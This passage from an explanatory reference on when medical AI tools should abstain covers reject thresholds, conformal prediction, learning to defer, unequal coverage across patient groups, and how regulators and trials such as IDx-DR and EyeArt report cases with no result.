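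Someone has to supply the costs, but they are usually unknown, according to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018). The cost of abstaining may also vary between cases, since a review at three in the morning can take a doctor away from a sicker patient. The version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives each case its own cost of abstaining, but most research assumes a constant cost, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues.

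A hospital that can't agree on how to weigh errors against staff reviews can set a limit instead. It might cap the number of cases that staff can review and minimize errors within that cap, or cap the error rate and have the tool answer as many cases as possible. Kompa and colleagues point out that setting such limits and assigning explicit weights are two ways of expressing the same choice, so a hospital that sets a limit has also weighed errors against reviews, even if it didn't mean to.

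*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* reports results for a model tested on breast cancer data, which illustrate how to work out that trade-off. The first two columns are the published results, and the others are calculated from them.

| Coverage | Accuracy of the answers | Errors per 1,000 cases | Extra reviews per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
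| 100% | 78.7% | 213 | – |
| 70% | 88.6% | 80 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 93.9% | 31 | 4.1 |
| 30% | 96.2% | 11 | 10.5 |

The early reviews prevent more errors per review than the later ones. A hospital that stops at 50% coverage has implicitly decided that an error is somewhere between four and ten times as bad as a review.

### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's rule gives the best result only if the tool estimates each patient's probability of disease exactly. If it reports 0.008 for a group of patients whose true probability is 0.03, it will clear them at an average loss of 1.5 per patient, three times the loss from reviewing them. Such a mistake is hard to detect near a threshold of 0.01. Even if a developer follows up 300 cleared patients and finds no disease, the result only just supports a claim that the true rate is below 1%.

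*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each possible answer. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds from the tool's measured performance when its scores are estimates, as they always are in medicine. For a tool with two answers, the procedure looks roughly like this:

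1. Clinicians and the developer agree on the costs, or on a limit for reviews or errors.
2. The developer runs the finished model on cases it has never seen and whose outcomes are known.
3. For each possible pair of cutoffs, one for "clear" and one for "disease", the developer adds up the cost of the misses, false alarms and reviews.
4. The developer picks the cheapest pair and tests it on a fresh set of cases, because the winner on any one set owes something to luck.

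The scores then only have to rank patients correctly. A score of 0.008 doesn't have to mean a 0.8% chance of disease, as long as patients with lower scores are less likely to be ill. But the disease must be as common in the test cases as in the clinic, or the developer has to reweight them. If half the test patients are ill and only 2% of the clinic's are, then without reweighting the developer will greatly overestimate misses and greatly underestimate false alarms.

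Judging a tool by its overall accuracy, rather than by how harmful its errors are, can be misleading. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model looked for abnormalities in images of the digestive tract after a change in image resolution. Its accuracy was 68.3% when it answered every case and 85.2% when it answered only the most confident quarter. Most of the gain came from recognizing normal images. Even within that quarter, the model missed 39% of the abnormal images, which would be a very poor result if a miss did 50 times as much harm as a false alarm.

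### Where the confidence score comes from

A threshold is useful only if the score it applies to separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. Developers can get such a score in several ways.

#### The model's own output

Most image classifiers give each possible diagnosis a score between 0 and 1, and the simplest approach treats the highest score as the tool's confidence. This approach needs no extra computing, and more complex methods do not consistently beat it, according to Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*.

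A model can be confident in a wrong answer, so having it abstain when its confidence is low does not always help. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that use intensive care records and chest X-rays to identify 25 conditions. They measured how well each model ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model scored 0.739 when it answered every case, but abstaining lowered its score to 0.705, averaged over a range of thresholds. Especially for the rarer conditions, the model tended to be less confident in its correct predictions than in its incorrect ones, so it withheld predictions it should have kept. Its overall calibration looked good, which hid the problem.

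The researchers then tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a model's raw outputs by the same number. The score stayed at 0.705, as expected, because the correction makes the outputs less extreme but leaves them in the same order, so the tool still abstains on the same cases. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised the score to 0.764, even though the overall calibration error more than doubled, so a buyer who asked only about calibration would have picked the version with the worse score.

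#### Disagreement between models

A developer can train an *ensemble* of several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. A variant called *dropout* takes less computation. It repeats the prediction on a single network with random parts switched off each time. The developer can also rotate the image slightly and check whether the answer changes.

Experts disagree about how well ensembles estimate uncertainty for unfamiliar patients. Kompa and colleagues say that ensembles and dropout give good estimates of uncertainty on data unlike the training set. Hendrickx and colleagues argue that a vote among classifiers doesn't show which kinds of case were in the training data, so it can reveal an ambiguous case but not a new one. The two groups may differ partly because Kompa and colleagues were writing about neural networks and Hendrickx and colleagues about ensembles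 in general. In either case, models trained on the same data can learn the same mistake and then agree on a wrong answer.

#### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A separate program can check whether an input resembles the training data before it reaches the main model, much as COMPOSER does with hospital records. The difficulty depends on how much the input differs from that data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) distinguishes "far" cases, such as a different type of scan, from "near" cases, such as the right type of scan showing a disease absent from the training data. The near cases are more dangerous because a user would probably notice the far ones.

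Developers often test tools on unsuitable inputs that are easy to detect. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a detector that was 99% accurate at separating brain scans from other images. The test used only 50 brain scans and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. It included no corrupted brain scans, which a hospital is much more likely to send by accident.

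In a harder test, researchers trained the breast cancer model in the table above on four of five subtypes and then gave it cases of the fifth. Its average uncertainty doubled, from 0.133 to 0.271. That is encouraging, but an average can double while uncertainty stays low for many individual patients, so a threshold would catch some of the new cases and miss others.

Nearly every hospital will eventually use a new scanner, whose images are similar to those a tool was trained on but not the same, and developers struggle to test for this change in advance. In mammography, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found little loss of performance on test images altered in the usual way, but substantial drops on images from other scanners. Tests on artificial images designed to imitate each scanner predicted the direction of the change in 96% of comparisons but underestimated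 its size.

#### Repeated answers from a language model

For a chatbot, a developer can ask the same question ten times and count how many replies agree. If eight name the same diagnosis, the agreement is 80%. Software has to decide which differently worded replies mean the same thing, and answering each question takes ten times as much computation. The method also measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a false fact about a drug can repeat it in all ten replies and score 100%.

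Another option is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, but companies don't always reveal them. For this reason, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, *Knowing When to Abstain*. A chatbot can also state its confidence in words, but Machcha and colleagues note that such statements, like repeated sampling, are hard to compare across models.

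### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed, adds a statistical guarantee to almost any of these scores. The tool gives a set of possible diagnoses that is large enough to include the right one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Papers on the subject call this share "coverage", but "inclusion rate" is a safer name because "coverage" can also mean the share of cases a tool answers.

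The developer needs *n* calibration cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training. For each one, the developer calculates

*s* = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis).

A high *s* means the model did badly on that case. If α is the share of misses the developer will tolerate, the next step is to sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

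where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score *q*. For a new patient *x*, the set contains every diagnosis *y* that the model does not consider too unlikely:

*C*(*x*) = { *y* : 1 − *f*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *q* },

where *f*(*y* | *x*) is the model's probability for that diagnosis. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the probability that *C*(*x*) includes the correct diagnosis is at least 1 − α.

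Suppose a skin tool has nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85, and the developer accepts a miss rate of 20%. Then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40.

| New patient | Mole | Melanoma | Other | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Mole |
| B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Mole, melanoma |
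| C | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 | Empty |

A developer could let the tool answer for patient A and abstain for the others. B's set shows which two diagnoses a specialist has to tell apart, and C's shows that no diagnosis fits well enough. With a miss rate of 10%, *k* rises to 9 and *q* to 0.85, and C's set then contains all three diagnoses. With 5%, *k* would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so every set would automatically include all three diagnoses. The developer would need at least 19 calibration cases to avoid this.

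#### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies on average over patients like those in the calibration set. Kompa and colleagues compare it to the average five-year survival rate for a cancer, which is not a forecast for one person. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a guarantee for each patient is impossible in general without further assumptions.

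A good average can hide poor results for one group. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin tool whose patients are 95% white and 5% black. If the tool's sets of possible labels included the right one for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients, the average would still be just over 90%. In their own experiment with seven types of skin lesion, the sets included the right label more often than promised for common moles and less often for melanoma.

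Forecasts can have a similar problem. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, examined predicted ranges for the brain scans and test scores of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Overall, the true values fell within the ranges as often as guaranteed, but standard methods fell short for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 checks. For patients with more severe symptoms or genetic risk, the shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points. Some groups were too small for separate calibration to fix this. In one of the two patient cohorts, separate calibration with a 95% target achieved only 58% coverage for people with two copies of a high-risk gene variant. Zhong and colleagues got most groups back to the target by reusing training cases for calibration and never letting a group's range become narrower than the general one.

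The guarantee also fails when the population changes. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a model to find tumors in tissue images from three hospitals. The guaranteed inclusion rate held for new images from those hospitals but not for images from two others. It also failed at the original hospitals when they changed the proportion of images with tumors. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guaranteed rate. A hospital buying such a tool should therefore ask who will supply and label the local cases for recalibration.

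#### Why a set is not a threshold

Mehrtens and colleagues advise against letting a tool answer whenever its set contains exactly one diagnosis, as patient A's does, because the guarantee covers all the sets together and not the sets with one diagnosis alone. Suppose a tool has two possible answers and an inclusion rate of 90%. It could give one correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and one wrong answer for 10%, which makes its selective error 11%. It would also meet the guarantee if it gave both answers for 90% of patients and one wrong answer for the other 10%, but its selective error would then be 100%.

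The second tool is an extreme case, but it shows why a developer who wants reliable single answers should use a method designed for them. One such method searches for a confidence threshold above which the tool's accuracy reaches a chosen level, with a small, stated chance that it falls short. This method needs more data, and in the tissue experiment 10,000 calibration images supported claims of higher accuracy than 1,000 did. Conformal prediction also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a chatbot's free text doesn't have, so Machcha and colleagues applied it to multiple-choice questions.

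### Learning to defer

The cost example assumed a reviewer who is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses 10% of diseased patients and raises no false alarms. The expected cost of a review is then 0.5 + (0.1 × 50 × *p*), or 0.5 + 5*p*. The lower limit rises only from 0.010 to 0.011. The upper limit drops from 0.5 to about 0.08, because above that point treating the patient as ill has a lower expected cost than a review that might miss the disease. A developer who ignores the reviewer's errors would therefore send many patients for review when the tool should treat them as ill.

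*Learning to defer* takes the human's weaknesses into account. A second model, the router, learns from past cases when the AI is more likely to be right and when the person is. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that applies this idea to medical images. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score and defers to the clinician in the ranges where the clinician does better. CoDoC doesn't use the image or change the AI, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product it isn't allowed to modify.

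CoDoC smooths these estimates because positive cases are scarce. Even the large British mammography dataset had only 243 cancers for fitting the router. With so few, many thresholds perform equally well on past cases but differently on new ones. In that dataset, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without detecting fewer cancers than the usual two readers.

The researchers also tested CoDoC on tuberculosis, using five commercial programs that read chest X-rays from Bangladesh. For three of them, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% while maintaining sensitivity. For the other two, they showed that no rule for deferring based on the confidence score could have brought a significant improvement. If the AI and the clinician tend to fail at the same scores, deferring to the clinician doesn't help in any score range. A hospital can check for this on its own past cases before it pays for a system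 like CoDoC.

Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings for CoDoC as hypothetical. The study combined AI scores with decisions that clinicians had already made, so no clinician received a deferred case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* that clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses when a tool told them it had abstained than when they had no AI at all. If that holds elsewhere, testing deferral on past decisions makes it look safer than it is.

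Later work has looked for larger differences between people and machines. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at detecting cirrhosis of the liver, and the model was better at detecting early scarring. When the cases were divided between them, radiologists needed to make 74% to 92% fewer assessments.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested routers on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A router that chose between them was also right 92.0% of the time. When the router could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to a person.

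That is a large gain, but it may come from differences between conditions rather than between individual patients. A version of the router that was given only the condition, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%, even though it had to make the same choice every time for a given condition. A hospital might get much of the benefit from a written rule that names the conditions for which radiologists should see the AI's opinion. The dataset was small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, so the router couldn't learn which doctors were better at spotting fractures.

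Researchers are also refining what a tool defers and to whom. *DeferredSeg* (2026) describes a system that outlines structures in medical images and defers individual regions, so an expert might redraw one blurred edge of a tumor instead of the whole outline. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses fatigue in the people who review deferred cases. A system that treats a radiologist's accuracy as fixed could keep sending difficult cases to someone at the end of a long shift.

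### One threshold, unequal coverage

A single threshold can affect groups of patients very differently. Suppose a tool serves 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, and its scores tend to be lower for group B because the training data contained few people from that group.

| | Patients | Answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 810 | 90% | 41 | 5% |
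| Group B | 100 | 60 | 60% | 9 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | 87% | 50 | 6% |

Patients in group B are four times as likely to wait for a review, and those who get an answer are three times as likely to get a wrong one, even though the bottom row looks acceptable. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can widen existing gaps in this way, because uncertainty is often concentrated in groups that are underrepresented in the training data.

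Declining more often may not help every group of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets, one of them medical. In all five, average accuracy improved as the models declined more often. The groups with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others, and in one dataset of photographs their accuracy fell.

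The medical task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It will then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, and may be confidently wrong about them. These patients, some of them still undiagnosed, need the tool most. As the model abstained more, its accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

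A developer can set a separate threshold for each group, but this needs enough labeled cases from every group and forces a choice between fewer errors and more answers. In the example above, raising group B's threshold might bring its selective error down towards 5%, but even fewer of its patients would then get an answer. Lowering the threshold would equalize coverage but probably increase errors. The better choice depends on what happens to patients who don't get an answer. Declining may be preferable to giving a doubtful answer if the patient then has a short wait for a good specialist, but not if the referral never leads to an appointment.

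Jones and colleagues had more success by training the model to perform about equally well in every group before allowing it to abstain. Abstention then improved accuracy in all the groups. The method requires group labels in the training data, such as which chest X-ray patients had a tube, so someone has to know in advance which patients the model is likely to fail.

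## Counting the unanswered cases when accuracy is tested

A tool that declines the cases it would have got wrong looks more accurate even if none of its answers has improved, as with the breast cancer model described above. Abstention is meant to work that way, but to interpret a published accuracy figure, a reader also needs to know how many cases the tool declined and how many of those patients were ill.

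Most diagnostic studies report *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and *specificity*, the share of people without it who test negative. If researchers leave cases where the test gave no result out of both calculations, readers can't tell from either figure that there were any.

### Two devices with the same model

Some devices run a quality filter that discards poor images before the diagnostic model analyzes them. In an appendix on validation, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices warns that some of the discarded images may be good pictures of difficult cases. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", because the chance that a result is missing depends on what the result would have been. The FDA is concerned that the accuracy figures may be misleading and that more patients than necessary may go without a result.

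Its example is a pair of imaginary devices, A and B, that detect a skin disease with a phone camera. They use the same diagnostic model, but A has a stricter image-quality filter. A will probably score better in a test, because some of the images that only A discards are difficult cases.

The FDA gives no figures, but suppose 100 patients have the disease, 80 with typical lesions and 20 with unusual ones. Tools A and B use the same model, which detects 76 of the typical cases and 10 of the unusual ones. B answers for every patient, while A gives no answer for 16 of the unusual cases, including 8 that the model would have detected.

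| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease who get an answer | 84 | 100 |
| Cases detected | 78 | 86 |
| Sensitivity among answered cases | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Sensitivity if every discarded case is a miss | 78.0% | 86.0% |

The third row makes A look like the better device, although it finds eight fewer patients.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers examine the discarded cases to check that the filter is not removing difficult ones. It also describes it as good practice to look at the proportion of cases dropped and to run a worst-case analysis that assumes the model would have failed on all of them, as in the last row. The same appendix advises manufacturers to fix their study plans in advance, including how they will select and process archived data. It would be sensible to fix the strictness of the filter at the same time, so that manufacturers can't choose the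 most flattering setting after seeing the results.

A worst-case figure can also mislead because it scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. A manufacturer judged on that figure alone would do best to have the tool guess every time, which would lead to more confident errors. Judging the tool only on the cases it answers rewards excessive deferral. A regulator or buyer therefore needs both figures, along with the share of cases the tool answers.

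This part of the draft covers quality filters, not tools that decline because the model is unsure, but the same arithmetic applies to those tools. Their manufacturers can often also report accuracy with the withheld predictions included, as in the EchoGo Amyloidosis summary.

### Reporting standards for indeterminate results

The FDA addressed this issue long before it wrote about AI, in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance is final but nonbinding, and covers tests that classify people as positive or negative. In it, the FDA warns that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the performance figures. One option is to calculate the figures with the equivocal results counted once as positive and once as negative. The agency adds that this won't suit every test and advises manufacturers to consult its statisticians.

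The 2007 guidance also recommends that manufacturers report how many people the researchers planned to test, tested, analyzed and left out, and that they give the number of ambiguous results separately for people with and without the condition. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a tool gives no result for 30 of the 1,000. The overall no-result rate is 3% whichever patients those are. If all 30 are healthy, sensitivity is unaffected, but if all 30 are ill, the tool has given no result for 30% of the people it is supposed to find.

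Shinkins (2013) found that research on test accuracy often overlooked inconclusive results, and warned that failing to report them can lead to misleading conclusions about a test's accuracy and usefulness. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of an explanation of the STARD reporting standard for diagnostic studies, cites frequencies of up to 40% for such results.

STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy) now has a version for AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They consulted more than 240 people and added or changed 18 items, but kept the original wording of the rule on indeterminate results. Under that rule, item 19 of the STARD-AI checklist, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results from either the tool or the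 reference standard. Under other items, they should state how they handled missing data and include a diagram of the flow of participants and a table comparing the tool's results with the reference standard.

Item 19 of the checklist doesn't prescribe a method for handling indeterminate results, so researchers can comply by writing that they excluded them all. Readers can then look in the flow diagram for the number excluded. The comparison table is more useful if it has a separate row for cases with no result, but the checklist doesn't require one.

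### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is a screening system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. It tells primary care staff to refer the patient to an eye specialist if it detects "more than mild" disease, and to screen the patient again in 12 months if it does not. Its third possible output is "insufficient image quality".

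*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. IDx, the software's manufacturer, funded the trial. The operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye and submitted them to the software. If it rejected the images, they could make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make up to three more. Afterwards, a certified photographer took wider images with a different camera, and expert graders used these to decide whether the patient had the disease.

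Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 852 received a reference grade from the experts. IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of them.

| IDx-DR output | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| No result | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

Abràmoff and colleagues left the 33 out of their main analysis. Sensitivity was then 173 out of 198, or 87.4%, against a threshold of 85%. Specificity was 556 out of 621, or 89.5%, against a threshold of 82.5%. (Their headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model, which for specificity also corrects for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.)

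In the next table, only the first row comes from the trial. The other rows are this reference's own recalculations from the trial's counts.

| How the 33 no-results count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 173/198 (87.4%) | 556/621 (89.5%) |
| As referrals | 183/208 (88.0%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |
| As all-clears | 173/208 (83.2%) | 579/644 (89.9%) |
| As errors, whatever the patient's condition | 173/208 (83.2%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |

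The second and third rows follow the FDA's 2007 advice. The last row is the worst case that the 2025 draft recommends calculating, so it is a lower limit rather than a forecast. It assumes that the clinic sends home all ten patients with the disease and refers all 23 without it, which no single way of treating patients could produce.

If all 33 patients see a specialist, the screening program finds slightly more of the disease than the published figure suggests, but 23 of the referrals are unnecessary. If nobody follows them up, the program detects 173 of 208 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of about 83%, which is below the 85% the researchers expected the device to reach. The trial would still have succeeded, because its formal test was whether the researchers could rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 88%.

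The ten patients also show why staff shouldn't treat a missing result as reassurance. About 30% of the patients without a result had the disease, compared with 4% of those whom IDx-DR cleared. The trial can't show whether the images from patients without a result were poor or just difficult. The experts graded all 33 of these patients, but they had better photographs, which professionals took through widened pupils.

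#### Conflicting counts

Later documents give different numbers for the same trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the FDA's 2022 summary for an updated version, lists 850 patients with a reference grade, 31 of them without a result. Its totals imply that only five of the 31 had the disease. With these numbers, the original version's worst-case sensitivity is 173 out of 203, or 85.2%, just above the 85% threshold rather than below it.

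The summary does not explain the difference. The analysis included two fewer patients, which could account for at most two of the five missing cases. The FDA's original summary is also inconsistent, listing 33 cases with no result in one place and 38 in another. With numbers this small, reclassifying a few patients can change whether a device appears to meet its threshold. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which count is correct.

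#### Patients without a reference grade

In the trial paper, Abràmoff and colleagues calculated their own worst-case sensitivity, 80.7%, by assuming that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 people who had no completed expert grade. This calculation tests how much the missing reference grades could matter. It does not count the 33 no-results, which came from other patients, as errors.

Together, the two groups make up the 73 patients whom the researchers could not analyze. They differed from the other participants, as these shares, calculated from the trial's counts, show:

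| Patients | Completed the trial | Not analyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 604 | 38 (6%) |
| 65 and over | 288 | 35 (12%) |
| White | 557 | 34 (6%) |
| Black | 265 | 34 (13%) |
| Clear or artificial lens | 772 | 38 (5%) |
| Cloudy lens, or lens not gradable | 120 | 35 (29%) |

Cloudy lenses are an obvious cause, since a cataract blocks the camera's view of the retina. Abràmoff and colleagues reported a statistically significant difference only for the lens, not for average age or race. But a simple comparison of the counts above gives *p*-values of about 0.003 for age and 0.001 for race. Choosing comparisons after seeing the data exaggerates their significance, and the published table combines the AI's no-results with missing reference grades. A clinic with many older or Black patients still has good reason to ask for the AI's no-result rate in each group.

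### What staff should do after no result

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's 2018 summary, includes the warnings in the device's labeling. If the test gives no result, staff should always retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye care provider. The warning is stronger if drops have already widened the patient's pupils. The patient should then see an eye care provider, because the failure to get a usable image may be a sign of sight-threatening retinopathy or another abnormality such as a cataract.

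This instruction supports counting no-results as referrals, but only if clinics follow it and patients keep their appointments. The trial measured the accuracy of the device and its images, not what happened to the 33 patients afterwards.

The device's high coverage also depended on repeat imaging and eye drops. Only 65% of participants completed the imaging protocol on the first attempt, and 24% needed drops before IDx-DR could give a result. A clinic that doesn't use drops should therefore expect far more no-results than the trial's 4%, and rates in everyday use may differ from trial rates for other reasons too.

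IDx-DR's authorization created a device class whose binding conditions also apply to later retinal screening software. Manufacturers must test performance "across the range of available device outcomes", and the labeling must summarize performance for each output, with confidence intervals. The conditions don't mention cases where the software gives no result, but it is reasonable to infer that they cover these cases, since "insufficient image quality" is one of the outputs.

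### How later retinal devices report it

#### EyeArt

Eyenuk's EyeArt detects more-than-mild retinopathy and the more advanced, vision-threatening form. Innolitics' *EyeArt*, a copy of the FDA's 2020 summary, reports the results much more fully than the IDx-DR paper does. Its tables have a row for eyes that EyeArt could not grade and a column for eyes that the experts could not grade. They also give a "sensitivity considering ungradables", which counts every diseased eye without a result as a miss.

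These figures are for the larger part of the trial, in which clinics could recruit high-risk patients. The last two columns are calculated from the summary's counts.

| Condition and setting | Sensitivity, answered eyes | Sensitivity, no-results as misses | No result, diseased eyes | No result, other eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild, primary care | 92/99 (93%) | 92/104 (88%) | 5% | 3% |
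| More than mild, ophthalmology | 28/29 (97%) | 28/33 (85%) | 12% | 1% |
| Vision-threatening, primary care | 22/24 (92%) | 22/28 (79%) | 14% | 3% |

In all three rows, EyeArt left diseased eyes ungraded more often than other eyes, the pattern the FDA warns about. The gap is widest for the patients a delay could harm most. But the numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 79% runs from 59% to 96%. In a smaller group of primary care patients recruited in sequence, EyeArt graded all 11 eyes with more than mild disease and detected the disease in each.

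These percentages are not directly comparable with those for IDx-DR, because EyeArt's summary counts eyes and the IDx-DR trial counted patients. If a patient with disease in both eyes gets a positive result for one and no result for the other, the count by eye includes a miss, even though the clinic would refer the patient.

Both manufacturers call coverage "imageability" and calculate it only for cases the experts could grade, which leaves out some of the hardest cases. In the primary care group in the table, EyeArt gave no result for 3% of the eyes the experts could grade and for 5 of the 16 they couldn't. Its coverage across all 670 eyes was 96.1%, compared with the reported 96.8%. The lower figure is more relevant to a clinic, which has to deal with all of its patients.

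No-results can also distort tests of consistency. In a separate study, IDx's operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the device's answers agreed 99.6% of the time. That figure excludes five of the ten sets of images from one person, which the device rejected. Eyenuk's equivalent study counted "ungradable" as a possible result when calculating agreement, so a device that gave an answer on one attempt and none on the next would score lower.

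#### An updated IDx-DR

The 2022 update to IDx-DR replaced its image quality filter, so the old and new versions resemble the FDA's hypothetical devices. The manufacturer ran the new version on images from the original trial. Innolitics' copy of the summary gives both the usual figures and worst-case figures, in which every case without a result counts as an error.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
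|---|---|---|
| Coverage on the first attempt | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| Coverage after all attempts | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Sensitivity, answered cases | 173/198 (87.4%) | 171/195 (87.7%) |
| Sensitivity, worst case | 173/203 (85.2%) | 171/203 (84.2%) |
| Specificity, answered cases | 556/621 (89.5%) | 553/614 (90.1%) |
| Specificity, worst case | 556/647 (85.9%) | 553/647 (85.5%) |

The new version ends up declining slightly more patients than the old one. It looks better on the cases it answers but worse in the worst case. The differences are much too small to show which version is more accurate, but they illustrate how the ranking can depend on the way no-results are counted.

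Overall, the new version gave ten fewer answers than the old one: two correct detections, one missed case, four false alarms and three correct all-clears. Half of those ten answers were wrong, compared with 11% of all the old version's answers. The new filter therefore seems to have removed cases that were difficult for the diagnostic model.

Whether that helps patients depends on the follow-up. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, the new version finds one more patient with the disease and sends three more healthy people to a specialist. If the clinic doesn't follow up with them, two patients whom the old version would have detected go untreated.

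### Figures to request before buying

A buyer can do most of these calculations with a table like the one for the IDx-DR trial, showing positive, negative and no-result outputs for patients with and without the disease. Manufacturers need this information for their own analysis, so they should be able to supply it. A buyer should request:

- the number of patients whom the researchers enrolled, tested and left out of the analysis, with reasons, including those without a reference grade
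- coverage after the first attempt and after the full protocol, with the number of retries and any extra steps such as eye drops
- sensitivity and specificity with no-results left out, counted as referrals and counted as errors, each as a fraction with a confidence interval
- the no-result rate by severity of disease, age, race and any condition that interferes with the test, such as cataract
- the reasons for the no-results, and whether an expert could read the rejected images
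- whether the figures count patients, eyes or images
- the software version tested, and the same figures again after any change to the quality filter or confidence threshold

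## Handing uncertain scans to a radiologist

Counting a no-result as a referral makes sense only if the scan then reaches someone who can read it. Radiology departments manage this through the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a report. A tool's output can determine which worklist a scan joins, its position in the queue and, in a few clinics, whether a radiologist sees it.

### From scanner to report

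A department that acts on a tool's confidence needs five steps, in this order:

1. Check that the scan is in scope. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sites document which scans go to each tool and which stay out, such as children's scans. Technologists also learn to judge whether an image is good enough for the tool.
2. Sort confident cases from uncertain ones. Software usually does this by comparing a score with a threshold. The tool in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* shows the result openly, labeling each of five findings "positive", "doubtful" or "negative".
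3. Route each group. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI tool that sends uncertain scans to manual review. Users should also pass a case to a radiologist if the image is poor or the output doesn't fit it.
4. Set a time limit for the review. The clock should start when the scan arrives, because a scan on which the software has stalled would otherwise never become overdue.
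5. Record whether the tool answered, why not if it didn't, and what the radiologist found. The American College of Radiology encourages manufacturers to show whether a scan is still processing, analyzed or rejected, and to give the reason for any rejection.

Each site has to choose its own time limit. An hour would be far too long for bleeding in the brain and needlessly short for a screening mammogram. In a consultation draft, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists also asks for the AI analysis to be ready before a person starts reading, so a department needs a rule for how long to wait for a slow result.

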